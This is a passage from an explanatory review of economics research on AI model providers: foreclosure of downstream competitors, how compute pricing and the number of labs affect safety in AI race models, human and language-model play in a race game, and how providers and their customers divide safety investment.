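In practice, the quantities held fixed here would change. If competitors became more willing to leave, as in the second row, the provider would raise their service quality from 0.4 to about 0.51, still below its own 0.6. A "no" in the table therefore means that the original quality gap is no longer profitable, though a smaller one might be.

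The model also treats the access fee as a fixed amount per competitor. Real providers mostly charge by use, so a competitor that stays but loses users would buy less. Degradation therefore costs the provider more than the formula implies.

Worse service also discourages competitors from improving their applications, because they have fewer users from whom to recover the expense. Besanson doesn't model competitors' safety work, but if part of what they spend on their applications goes on testing, degraded service could reduce that too. In a two-period version, the provider treats developers well until they have built their products around its model, then degrades their service as far as it can without making them switch.

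### Keeping the best model for a few customers

Besanson extends the model to tiered access, which he measures with two numbers. The tier gap is the difference in capability between the restricted and public models, divided by the capability of the restricted one. Partner exclusivity is the fraction of paying customers who can't get the restricted model. If the public model scores 60 on a test, the restricted one scores 80, and 95% of paying customers are excluded, the tier gap is 0.25 and partner exclusivity is 0.95.

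In the model, increasing either number raises the provider's gain from foreclosure, as long as the other is above zero. This advantage can also continue after a gap in service quality closes, because competition over ordinary service doesn't reveal the restricted model.

But the proof leaves out the fees that excluded customers would have paid for the better model. Exclusivity also counts all paying customers, most of whom may not compete with the provider. Denying a bank access to a restricted model may leave the bank worse off, but it doesn't help the provider's chatbot.

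### Which providers have the strongest incentive?

Besanson applied the model to four companies, using data from April 2026. He calls the result a comparative risk mapping and warns against reading it as a measurement. In the model, Google had the strongest incentive to degrade competitors' service, with an implied gap of 0.27, followed by OpenAI with 0.20. Microsoft had the means to favour its own products but had recently opened them to other companies' models. Anthropic's implied gap was only 0.02 for its consumer chatbot, since most of its revenue came from selling access. Its incentive was higher in coding, where Claude Code competes with tools built on Anthropic's own models. Besanson reports no public evidence that Anthropic had favoured Claude Code.

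The numbers deserve little weight. Several inputs are the author's judgement, and nobody had systematically measured real quality gaps. The figure for Google also doesn't follow from the formula. With the values the paper lists, Google's own service quality can't exceed 0.08, so the gap can't either. The same values put competitors' quality at about 0.19, which would mean Google serves them better than itself. The ranking is an informed opinion about which firms have large applications and captive customers and depend little on access fees.

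The model's main limit is that it has only one provider. In practice, a developer that gets poor service from Anthropic may be able to switch to OpenAI or Google, and software that routes requests between models makes this easier. The model includes such switching in η, but it can't show how other providers would respond. They might compete for the developer or degrade their own service too.

### A provider that doesn't compete with its customers

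In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu study a provider with no application of its own. The provider sets one price for fine-tuning and another for inference. Its two customers then decide how much data to use for fine-tuning, which improves their products, and finally set their own prices.

This provider has no reason to favour either customer, but its prices still affect how good their products are. When the customers compete harder on price, they earn less from a better product, so they have less reason to fine-tune. The provider then cuts its fine-tuning price, which partly offsets the weaker incentive. When they compete harder on quality, they fine-tune more and the provider charges more for it.

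Whether a policy helps consumers depends on the provider's compute costs and the customers' costs of preparing data. The table uses the paper's equations with invented costs to show the effects of doubling the measure of price competition and of a 20% compute subsidy.

| Effect | Low costs | High costs |
|---|---|---|
| Price competition: product price | −9% | −6% |
| Price competition: amount of fine-tuning | −17% | −6% |
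| Price competition: consumer benefit | −8% | +19% |
| Subsidy: consumer benefit per $1 spent | $1.25 | $0.74 |

When fine-tuning is cheap, customers do a lot of it, so quality can fall a long way and consumers lose more from worse products than they gain from lower prices. When it is expensive, there is little fine-tuning to lose, and the lower price matters more. Subsidies, by contrast, increase fine-tuning a lot when it is cheap and only a little when it is expensive, though a very generous subsidy can waste money even when costs are low.

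Stronger competition on quality always helps consumers in this model. It also raises the provider's profit and lowers its customers' profits. A provider without its own application therefore gains when its customers compete harder on quality. Besanson's provider, by contrast, may gain by making its customers' products worse.

### Telling exclusion from caution

A supplier that refuses a careless competitor may be protecting the public, its own market share, or both. Its motive doesn't determine whether the refusal benefits society. Suppose unrestricted release of a model would cause expected harm of $10 billion, and restricting it costs excluded customers $2 billion in lost benefits. If the restriction prevents 60% of the harm, society gains $4 billion, even if the supplier only wanted to hurt its rivals. If it prevents 5%, society loses $1.5 billion.

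Outsiders can often see facts that fit one explanation better than the other.

| Observable fact | Fits exclusion better | Fits caution better |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the supplier refuses | Competitors, even those that pass its safety tests | Anyone who fails the tests, competitor or not |
| When its terms change | After it launches or buys a competing product | After a worrying test result or an incident |
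| How it treats its own products | They use the withheld input freely | They face the same limits |
| Whether buyers can regain access | It states no conditions | It publishes conditions and restores access to buyers that meet them |
| What else the buyer can get | A dearer substitute that is just as dangerous | No comparable substitute |

Substitutes matter because a refusal that only forces a competitor to pay a bit more elsewhere can weaken it without making anyone safer.

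Comparing how a provider treats competitors and other customers is better evidence of why it refuses access than a list of refusals. Suppose a provider turns down six of ten competitors and two of ten other applicants. If all eight failed the same security check and everyone who passed got access, caution explains the pattern well. If the six rejected competitors passed the check, exclusion is the better explanation.

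Rey and Tirole note that a supplier may have innocent reasons to give better terms to a developer it has bought. If it also changes the terms for outside developers, foreclosure becomes a more likely explanation.

To detect quiet degradation, Besanson proposes sending identical requests through a provider's own application and through the service it sells to others, at the same time of day and over several months. Testers would allow for differences in price and usage limits, but the results would still be noisy because a provider's own application often has extra software around the model.

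Without such tests, complaints are hard to interpret. In early 2026 developers complained that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model had got worse, and some suspected the company had moved compute to other projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. A shortage of capacity or a change in users' requests could have produced the same complaints.

When a supplier restricts access to a model, Besanson would check whether it published its reason in advance, gives access to competitors with a comparable need, and has set technical conditions for wider release. He judged that Anthropic's Mythos programme met all three criteria in April 2026. But a supplier can choose safety conditions that its competitors are likely to fail, such as experience with a type of data centre that only the supplier owns. Outsiders would then have to ask whether the condition reduces the danger and whether a competitor could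 meet it another way.

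## Theory and laboratory games: what dearer compute does to safety in a race

A supplier that refuses a customer or raises its price makes the world safer only if developers then build less dangerous systems. Economists use race models to study whether they would. In these models, developers divide their effort between speed and safety, and faster developers are more likely to win a prize.

Much of this work builds on a model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each developer starts with some level of capability and gives up part of it to take precautions. The developer with the most capability left wins, and the winner's precautions determine the probability of disaster. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a developer minds losing to a rival.

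Suppose precautions of 0.3 reduce capability by 0.3 and give a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. If the leader is 0.3 ahead and both developers care only about winning, the leader can't raise its precautions above 0.3, because its rival could skip precautions and overtake it. The probability of disaster is then 70%. If the rival values a safe victory by the leader half as much as its own, the leader can raise its precautions to 0.6.

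In this model, a wide lead makes the race safer, which suggests that withholding from the leader would be dangerous and withholding from a laggard would help. But capability in the model is a matter of luck, so it includes nothing that a supplier could withhold.

### A race in which developers buy compute

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy their capability. Each developer pays a price of r per unit of compute and divides what it buys between performance, meaning how capable its system is, and safety:

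performance: p = B × Xp^β

safety: s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

The symbols mean:

- Xp and Xs: the compute that goes into performance and into safety
- B and A: how productive each kind of work is
- β: the percentage rise in performance from 1% more performance compute
- α: the percentage rise in safety from 1% more safety compute, if performance stays the same
- θ: the percentage fall in safety when performance rises by 1%

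θ measures the safety-performance trade-off. It is high if more capable systems are much harder to make safe. It can even be negative if only safe systems sell, as may be true of self-driving cars. Jensen and colleagues chose these formulas because neural networks have improved with compute in roughly this way. They have much less evidence that safety work does the same.

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 9 is nine to one, or 90%. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. If one developer has a performance of 60 and the other 40, the stronger one wins 60% of the time. Each developer then tries to maximise

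expected payoff = σ × q − (1 − σ) × d − r × (Xs + Xp),

where q is its chance of winning, σ is the probability that nobody causes a disaster, and d is what a disaster costs each developer. The prize is worth 1, and nobody collects it after a disaster.

In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, so σ is 81% when two developers are each 90% safe. In the other version, only the winner can cause one, so σ is 90%. The main version suits dangers that arise while developers are still testing and releasing models, and the other suits a race towards one decisive system.

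### When a higher price makes developers safer

According to the paper's first claim, a higher compute price makes identical developers safer if θ is greater than α/β and less safe if θ is smaller.

To see why, take away 1% of a developer's compute, half of it or any other split that leaves its spending shares unchanged. Less safety work lowers safety by α%. Performance also falls by β%, and a weaker system is easier to make safe, so this raises safety by θ × β%. Safety rises overall only if θ × β is greater than α. (The paper's introduction words this condition the wrong way round, but its derivation and results agree with the version given here.)

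If α and β are both 0.5, halving compute multiplies the odds of safety by 0.5^(0.5 − 0.5θ), which is 1.19 when θ is 1.5 and 0.84 when θ is 0.5. If a developer's probability of safety starts at 90%, it rises to 91.5% in the first case and falls to 88.3% in the second.

But developers wouldn't keep their spending shares fixed, so the table compares this shortcut with a full solution of the paper's equations for two identical developers. They start at odds of nine to one and lose only the prize in a disaster. When the price of compute doubles, each developer spends almost as much money as before and gets about half as much compute.

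| Effect of doubling the price | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of safety multiplied by (fixed shares) | 0.84 | 1.19 |
| Odds of safety multiplied by (developers adjust) | 0.89 | 1.10 |
| Share of compute spent on safety | 18% → 20% | 22% → 20% |

The adjustment makes both effects smaller, because developers move some compute into safety when more expensive compute makes them less safe, and move some out when it makes them safer. In this example, doubling the price changes each developer's chance of causing a disaster from 10% to 11.2% in the first case and 9.2% in the second, so price is a rather weak tool in either direction.

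We need an estimate of θ to judge which column is closer to the truth, and Jensen and colleagues don't offer one. They cite an experiment in which models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they got larger. This is consistent with α being close to β, which would put the threshold near 1, but it doesn't provide an estimate of θ.

The formulas also become implausible for very large cuts. With θ at 0.5 and fixed shares, a developer that loses 99% of its compute loses 90% of its performance, but its chance of causing a disaster rises from 10% to 26% because it does so little safety work. A developer with such a feeble system seems unlikely to become more dangerous. The model also does not let a developer leave the race, so its results apply better to price rises and mild rationing than to outright refusal to supply.

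### Favouring one developer

A supplier can also charge different developers different prices. The paper's second claim is that making compute cheap enough for a single developer can bring the probability of a safe outcome as close to 100% as one likes, provided that a disaster harms the developers beyond the loss of the prize. Rivals can no longer compete, so the favoured developer can put most of its compute into safety. A small discount can make a safe outcome less likely, because it leaves the race close and makes performance cheaper.

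Jensen and colleagues note that the second claim may fail if developers value a more capable system for its own sake, since the favoured developer would then keep trying to improve performance. A supplier also can't get the same result just by overcharging everyone else, because that would widen the lead without giving the favoured developer the cheap compute it needs to afford its safety work.

Claim three concerns a developer that gets more performance from the same compute than its rival. If any developer can cause a disaster and θ is low, giving this developer a discount is worse for safety than giving it to the rival, because a wider gap pushes the rival to cut corners. If θ is high enough, favouring the more productive developer is better, because a more secure lead relieves the pressure on it. If only the winner can cause a disaster, favouring the more productive developer is better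 whenever θ is above −1. But in the paper's example, where one developer was twice as productive and the discount was 50%, giving no discount to either developer was safest when θ was very high.

The fourth claim is that a discount for a careful developer, meaning one that thinks safety is expensive to achieve, is better than a discount for its rival if only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival is careless enough. If the two differ only a little, favouring the careful one can make the outcome less safe. When any developer can cause a disaster, even a large difference doesn't guarantee that favouring the careful one is better.

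An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a careful developer has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster and its rival has an 80% chance, so the chance that both avoid it is 72%. A discount for the careful developer raises its chance to 93%, but the rival cuts corners to keep up and falls to 75%, which lowers the overall chance to 70%. If the rival gets the discount instead, it feels less pressure and rises to 86%, while the careful developer slips only to 89%, so the overall chance rises to 77%. Jensen and colleagues found this pattern in many cases where the developers differed in how bad a disaster would be for them.

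A cloud company that gives its best prices to the developer with the best safety record could make a race more dangerous. The effect depends on how the other developers respond, which the company can't easily predict.

Jensen and colleagues tested the four claims numerically rather than proving them. They chose many combinations of values, had a computer repeatedly find each developer's best response to the others until none could gain by changing, and accepted a claim if it held in every case they tried. The claims are therefore reliable for ordinary values, but one could fail for a combination they didn't test.

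### How the number of developers matters

A refusal can also reduce the number of developers in the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies developers racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each developer divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI leads to catastrophe.

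When the same total resources are split among more developers, a larger share goes into speed, partly because speed matters more against many rivals. If a developer's chance of winning is its share of total speed, going 1% faster raises that chance by about 0.5% against one equal rival and by about 0.9% against nine. The developer gets all of this benefit but shares the added danger with everyone else.

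Giving each developer more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives depends on how many developers there are. With few developers, AGI is worth having on average, and extra resources can make it safer. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, explains that this is because developers spend more on both speed and safety. Above a critical number of developers, extra resources raise the risk. AGI is then bad on average for the developers themselves, but they race anyway because a catastrophe would hurt them even if they stayed out.

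If a chipmaker cuts every developer's allocation, AGI comes later. It is also less likely to end in catastrophe if there are more developers than the critical number, but more likely to if there are fewer. If the chipmaker instead refuses one developer and sells that developer's share to the others, fewer developers hold the same resources, and the risk falls whether there are many developers or few. A supplier that refuses a developer purely to weaken competition could therefore reduce the danger, though customers would have fewer developers to choose from.

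The result about the number of competitors doesn't hold in every model. In Polborn (2025), an earlier model by one of the same economists, competitors choose how recklessly to act without knowing where the danger begins, and adding competitors makes them less reckless. They choose a level of activity rather than divide a budget between speed and safety.

### A race of 18 months or 69

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the losses from racing. The race lasts for a "takeoff period", from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research. Each always uses 5% for safety research and whatever remains to serve customers.

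The danger rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the payoff of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, each lab has a chance of winning a commercial prize, and finishing a year earlier than a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by 2.5.

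In equilibrium the labs finish in 18 months. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they would take 69 months. The labs go so much faster on their own because they compete for the prize and because each counts only the third of the added danger that affects its own payoff. The table shows what happens without one or both of these incentives.

| What drives the labs | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
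|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and uncounted danger | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Uncounted danger only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If each lab already counts all the danger it adds, removing the contest lowers the probability only from 33% to 6%, or 39% of the improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the contest and the labs' disregard for danger multiply each other's effects. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger is three times as willing to take risks for the prize.

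These figures describe a scenario and aren't forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their compute on research, so the contest's large role partly reflects that choice. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest's average share falls to 44%. If that probability is below about 12%, or if takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, can make labs spend half their compute on research.

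The race is also slower in Gan's model when there are fewer labs. With two labs instead of three, takeoff lasts 28 months and the probability of catastrophe is 53%. With four, it lasts about 15 months and the probability is 81%. This agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, although in Gan's model the remaining labs don't get the missing lab's compute.

Cutting off one lab would achieve much less than a rule for all of them. If one of the three labs nearly stopped its research, the other two would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement under the common rule. UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from the other model, where a firm that convincingly commits to caution can lead its rivals to slow down. Rivals may also slow down in Gan's model, but this depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is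 small enough, they speed up when a competitor shows slight restraint.

### Why the models disagree about scarce compute

Gan doesn't vary the total amount of compute, but the paper's equations show what a shortage would do. Progress depends on the compute that goes into capability research, so if a supplier halved every lab's compute, each lab would want to double its research share from 50% to 100%. Because 5% goes to safety, the share could only reach 95%. Customers would bear almost the entire shortage, and takeoff would last 18.3 months instead of 18.

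The labs couldn't make up for a 75% cut in the same way. Takeoff would last about 22 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to about 65%.

Two assumptions produce this result. First, the labs' payoffs don't include revenue from customers, so the labs lose nothing by giving it up. A real developer that stopped serving customers would soon struggle to pay for its compute, so it would probably cut research compute more instead. Second, safety research depends on the share of compute that labs give it, not the amount, so a shortage slows capability research but not safety research.

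Jensen and colleagues make the opposite assumption about safety, that a developer with half the compute who gives safety the same share has half the safety compute. A shortage can therefore make developers less safe in their model. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, scarce resources also limit safety work, but whether a cut raises or lowers the risk depends on the number of developers. A supplier that wanted to reduce danger would need to know whether safety work runs short of compute when capability work does. Gan's assumption is closer to the truth if safety teams mostly need time and skilled people, and Jensen and colleagues' is closer if those teams need to run large experiments on the newest models.

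All three models leave out the supplier's own interests. The price that most improves safety may not be the one that earns the supplier the most money, and a supplier that competes with its customers has the motives for exclusion described in the previous section.

### Published findings and hidden models

In Gan's model, full sharing slows the race to the same pace as the common rule. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, all of them work from the same frontier and none can get ahead, so there is no contest. Because each lab's research also advances every lab and raises the danger at every lab in step, a lab weighing more speed against more danger faces the same trade-off as the industry as a whole.

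This bears on withheld model weights because labs gain a lead through secrecy. But publishing weights is only partial sharing, since it doesn't show how the developer trained the model, and the developer may already have used it privately for months. Gan acknowledges that such delays and private research would bring back some of the contest, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals. In Gan's theoretical model, catastrophe comes from AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The analysis doesn't include criminals who download an AI model and misuse it, although preventing this is one of the main reasons for keeping weights secret.

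Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about secrecy with a different model. Two firms choose how fast to develop, and each can respond to what the other does. A safety threshold rises steadily, for example as researchers learn to control more capable systems. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm passes the threshold.

Both firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high they stay near the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. At intermediate levels either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Pacing is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model, because it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. A supplier that announces a restricted model and describes its abilities undermines pacing less than one that keeps the model's existence secret.

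Mutual pacing can be worthwhile at moderate levels of danger. Suppose each firm's profit grows by 20% a year when both develop at full speed, and the safety threshold rises at half of full speed. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, the paper's equations imply that both firms do better pacing together than racing together once that hazard exceeds 10% a year. They may still race above that level, since neither wants to slow down alone.

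### Whether danger restrains a race

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, more danger makes racing less attractive. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that it doesn't, because the possible catastrophe affects a firm equally whether it goes first or second.

Suppose going first is worth 10 to a firm, going second is worth nothing, and either way there is a 20% chance of a disaster in which each firm loses 100. Going first has an expected value of −10 and going second −20, so both firms want to go first. If each firm would lose 1,000 in the disaster, the values are −190 and −200. The firms still race because the difference is still 10.

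The example assumes that a rival will go ahead if the firm waits. If waiting led the rival to wait too, neither would face the disaster, and waiting would be worth 0, which is better than −10. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can achieve this because each sees what the other is doing and can adjust its speed in response. The two papers therefore differ mainly on whether one firm's restraint can lead to another's.

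A chipmaker that supplies several developers could slow them all at once, so no developer would have to trust a rival to wait. If it slows only one, that developer is in the position Tan describes, where it faces the same danger but loses its chance of the prize. Tan proposes reducing the reward for going first, either by making developers liable for unsafe deployment or by having the winner share the prize.

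### People in a race game

All these models assume that developers calculate their best strategy. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave by having about 340 participants play a simplified race in pairs. In each round, participants chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps.

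Players also earned more in every round by choosing Unsafe. Each player earned 1 if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100, or each won 50 if they were level.

The winner then risked losing everything. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk and kept the money earned in each round.

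Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no significant difference. A separate test of how willing each person was to take risks didn't predict their choices either.

The rules may explain part of this. In a nine-round race, the average length, with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe end up with 59 each. If one chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the race with a 10% risk of losing everything and can expect about 99. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 7. Even at the highest risk, players therefore have a strong temptation to be slightly less safe than their opponent.

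The rival's previous move mattered more than the level of risk. After a rival's Unsafe move, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter. That last result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out first-round choices.

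Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they didn't randomly assign players to be ahead or behind. Their experiment is therefore weaker evidence that falling behind causes unsafe choices than the paper's title suggests. They also built a model in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. It fit the players' behaviour best when earnings mattered 200 times less than in their standard version, so the players were much less sensitive to payoffs than that version assumes.

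The game supports one claim of the race models, that developers respond to what their rivals do. It doesn't test the effect of more expensive compute, because players bought no inputs. A failure also hurt only the player who took the risk. In the game, a player who fell behind could gain ground by choosing Unsafe whenever the rival played Safe. A developer that has lost its chips may be just as tempted to cut corners, but without compute it may be unable to catch up however little it spends on safety.

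### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The averages for seven models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33% of the time.

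Each model's play was also less varied than people's. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, and people used all of them. Claude Opus 5 used only two, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano averaged 54%, almost the same as people, but about half its games fitted none of the patterns.

A model can produce plausible moves without understanding the game. In a comprehension test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that wasn't one of the seven, recalled 97% of the rules correctly but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Some of its choices also changed when the same game was described with different words and symbols.

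Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players and found that neither the number of players nor being behind had a consistent effect on safety. GPT-5-nano normally chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). When told to play a company whose boss liked taking risks, it chose Unsafe more often when it was leading (63%) than when it was last (50%). These results are better evidence of how a model responds to its instructions than of how a company would respond to a shortage of compute.

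## Theory: who pays for safety when companies build on someone else's model

In models of AI races, safety work slows a developer down. But it can save money for a company that builds its product on another firm's AI model, because that company pays for the model's mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies how a model provider and its customers divide this work.

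One of the paper's examples is a group of competing travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency may lose its reputation or pay a fine. The provider can train the model to avoid such errors, and each agency can train it further on its own data. The firms act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
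2. It bargains with each agency over an access fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety work to add.
4. The agencies compete for travellers.

An agency's cost per sale, before the access fee, is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β.

The symbols mean:

- a: the cost per sale with a perfectly trained model
- b: how much accidents add to the cost
- k: the agency's own safety training data
- n: the provider's safety training data, where 1 stands for the safety the model has before any extra work
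- ρ: how well the provider's general data suits an agency's needs, between 0 and 1
- β: how quickly more data reduces accidents

The provider's safety work makes every travel agency's chatbot safer, while an agency's safety work helps only that agency. The provider has no travel business of its own, so it has no reason to give the agencies poor service.

### The threat of exclusion sets the fee

Tsoy assumes that the provider and each agency split the gain from their own deal and take all the other deals as given. Economists call this "Nash-in-Nash" bargaining. Collard-Wexler, Gowrisankaran and Lee (2014), in *"Nash-in-Nash" Bargaining*, show that firms exchanging offers and counter-offers can arrive at almost exactly the prices this assumption implies.

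The agency pays the cost of running the model plus

φ × (its profit with access − its profit without access),

where φ is the provider's bargaining power, from 0 to 1. Profit with access here is what remains after running costs and safety work but before this payment. An agency without access would go back to its old methods while its competitors kept the chatbot.

This comparison makes exclusion a powerful threat. Suppose eight agencies offer services halfway between unrelated and identical, and any one of them would lose $10 million if it alone were shut out. With equal bargaining power, each pays the provider $5 million. But by the paper's equations, if none of them had the model, each would be only about $3 million worse off before fees, assuming safety costs are small. Each agency therefore ends up about $2 million poorer than if the model didn't exist, but still pays because the fee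 is less than the $10 million it would lose by refusing alone.

The provider in this model never carries out the threat. In other markets, firms do sometimes exclude partners to get better prices. Ho and Lee's *Equilibrium Provider Networks* (2019) used Californian data to simulate bargaining between health insurers and hospitals. It found that insurers generally gain more from excluding hospitals than society does, because excluding them lets insurers negotiate much lower rates.

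A higher fee takes money from a company that builds on someone else's AI but hardly affects its safety work, since avoiding an accident saves the company roughly the same amount whatever the fee. In Tsoy's model, overcharging therefore doesn't make customers less careful unless it drives them to stop using the AI.

### How the firms divide the work

Each agency adds data until another unit would cost more than it saves. This gives it a target for total safety:

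K = (β × b × A / λ)^(1/(1 + β)),

where A is how strongly the agency's profit responds to its cost per sale and λ is the price of a unit of data. If the provider's work contributes less than K, the agency makes up the difference. If it contributes more, the agency adds nothing. Customers therefore cut their own safety work when the provider does more, but total safety never falls.

This example again has eight agencies with equal bargaining power, ρ = 0.5, a data price of 1 for everyone and a target of 10. The agencies pay a subscription fee, a fixed sum on top of the cost of running the model. Because ρ is 0.5, a provider level of 4 contributes only 2 to each agency's safety, and a level of 16 contributes 4.

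| Provider's level | Provider spends | Each agency spends | All nine firms spend | Extra fees for the provider | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 72 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 67 | 4 | 10 |
| 16 | 15 | 6 | 63 | 12 | 10 |

The provider chooses a level of 4, but 16 would be best for the nine firms together. Going from 4 to 16 would cost the provider 12 and save the agencies 16. The provider would collect only half of that saving in higher fees, so it would lose 4. The agencies would together be willing to pay more for the extra work, but each bargains alone, after the provider has already invested.

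In this case the provider's underinvestment wastes money but doesn't make anyone's chatbot less safe, because the agencies make up the difference. This holds whenever the agencies' target is above 4.

Underinvestment can reduce safety when the provider does all the work, for example because the agencies' own data is very expensive. With β = 1 and the other values above, safety under the paper's equations would be about 20% below the level that is best for firms and consumers together. It would still be above the level that maximises the firms' joint profit, because competing agencies value safety more highly than the industry as a whole does.

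More bargaining power for the provider never lowers safety in this model. In the example, a provider with all the power would choose 16, and one with a quarter of it would do no extra safety work. *Buyer power and quality improvement* (Battigalli, Fumagalli and Polo, 2007) likewise finds that strong buyers discourage a supplier from improving its product, because they take more of the gain. This can leave even the buyers worse off. But *How Strong Buyers Spur Upstream Innovation* (Inderst and Wey, 2005) argues that buyers who can switch suppliers may push a supplier to invest more in cutting costs.

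Tsoy's result for competing providers lies between these views. If a customer could switch providers at some cost, it would pay a lower fee, but the original provider would invest just as much in safety. The return on extra safety work depends on how much it helps the customer, and a better alternative doesn't change that. But if switching were free, competition would eliminate the providers' profits and they would leave the market.

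The type of fee also affects the level the provider chooses. In the example, it would choose about 2.7 rather than 4 if the agencies paid by the amount of text they processed. Most providers already charge by use, and an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* expects Anthropic to drop subscriptions.

Restricting access also reduces the provider's incentive to do safety work, because fewer customers pay for it. If the provider served only seven of the eight agencies, its best level of safety work would fall from 4 to about 3.1. If it served four, it would do no extra safety work, and each remaining customer would have to spend 9 rather than 8 to reach the same target.

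Real customers differ. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) finds that some companies would improve a general model before selling it, some would sell it unchanged and others wouldn't use it at all. When Tsoy lets customers differ, each has its own safety target, so a company with little to lose from accidents may rely entirely on the provider while one with more to lose keeps investing in safety.

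### Why competing customers spend more on safety

An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take travellers from its competitors. The agency counts those travellers as a gain, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when they switch. With β = 1, the eight agencies aim for a safety level of 10, while the level that maximises industry profit is about 5.5.

This extra spending isn't necessarily wasteful, since lower costs also bring lower prices. The best level for the agencies, the provider and consumers together is about 9.9, almost exactly what the agencies choose, but this figure leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents. Tsoy shows that including the harm can be a reason for less safety work, though it usually seems like a reason for more. Safer chatbots are cheaper to use, so agencies sell more, and some accidents happen however much training the model has had.

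Competition pushes safety spending above what the industry would choose collectively, but more competitors can mean less safety. If two agencies shared the market instead of eight, their target would be about 13.9 rather than 10, because each would make more sales and so save more by making its chatbot safer.

### When a weak safety rule backfires

A minimum safety standard never lowers safety in Tsoy's model, although a very strict one may drive firms away from AI. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a weak standard can make products less safe if it applies only to the customer building on the model.

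In their simplest model, a provider raises a product's safety from zero and one customer then adds to it. Revenue equals the final safety level, and each firm's cost is the square of the amount it adds. Before either invests, the two firms agree on how to split the revenue.

Suppose they split it equally. Without any rule, each adds 0.25, safety is 0.5 and each earns 0.1875. A regulator then requires the customer's product to reach at least 0.4, which it already exceeds. The provider can now add nothing and leave the customer to reach 0.4 alone. The provider then earns half of 0.4, or 0.2, which is more than before. The customer's profit falls to 0.04, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

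Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect in the example. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives both firms a share, some weak standard backfires. They also find that rules for both firms can help everyone. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25. Neither firm would do this much work without a guarantee that the other would do its part.

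The two papers disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about how the provider gets paid. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the provider keeps its share of revenue however much work it leaves to the customer. In Tsoy's model, the firms set the fee after the provider has invested, and the fee depends on the customer's gain after paying for its own safety work. A provider that leaves more work to its customers therefore collects less from them.

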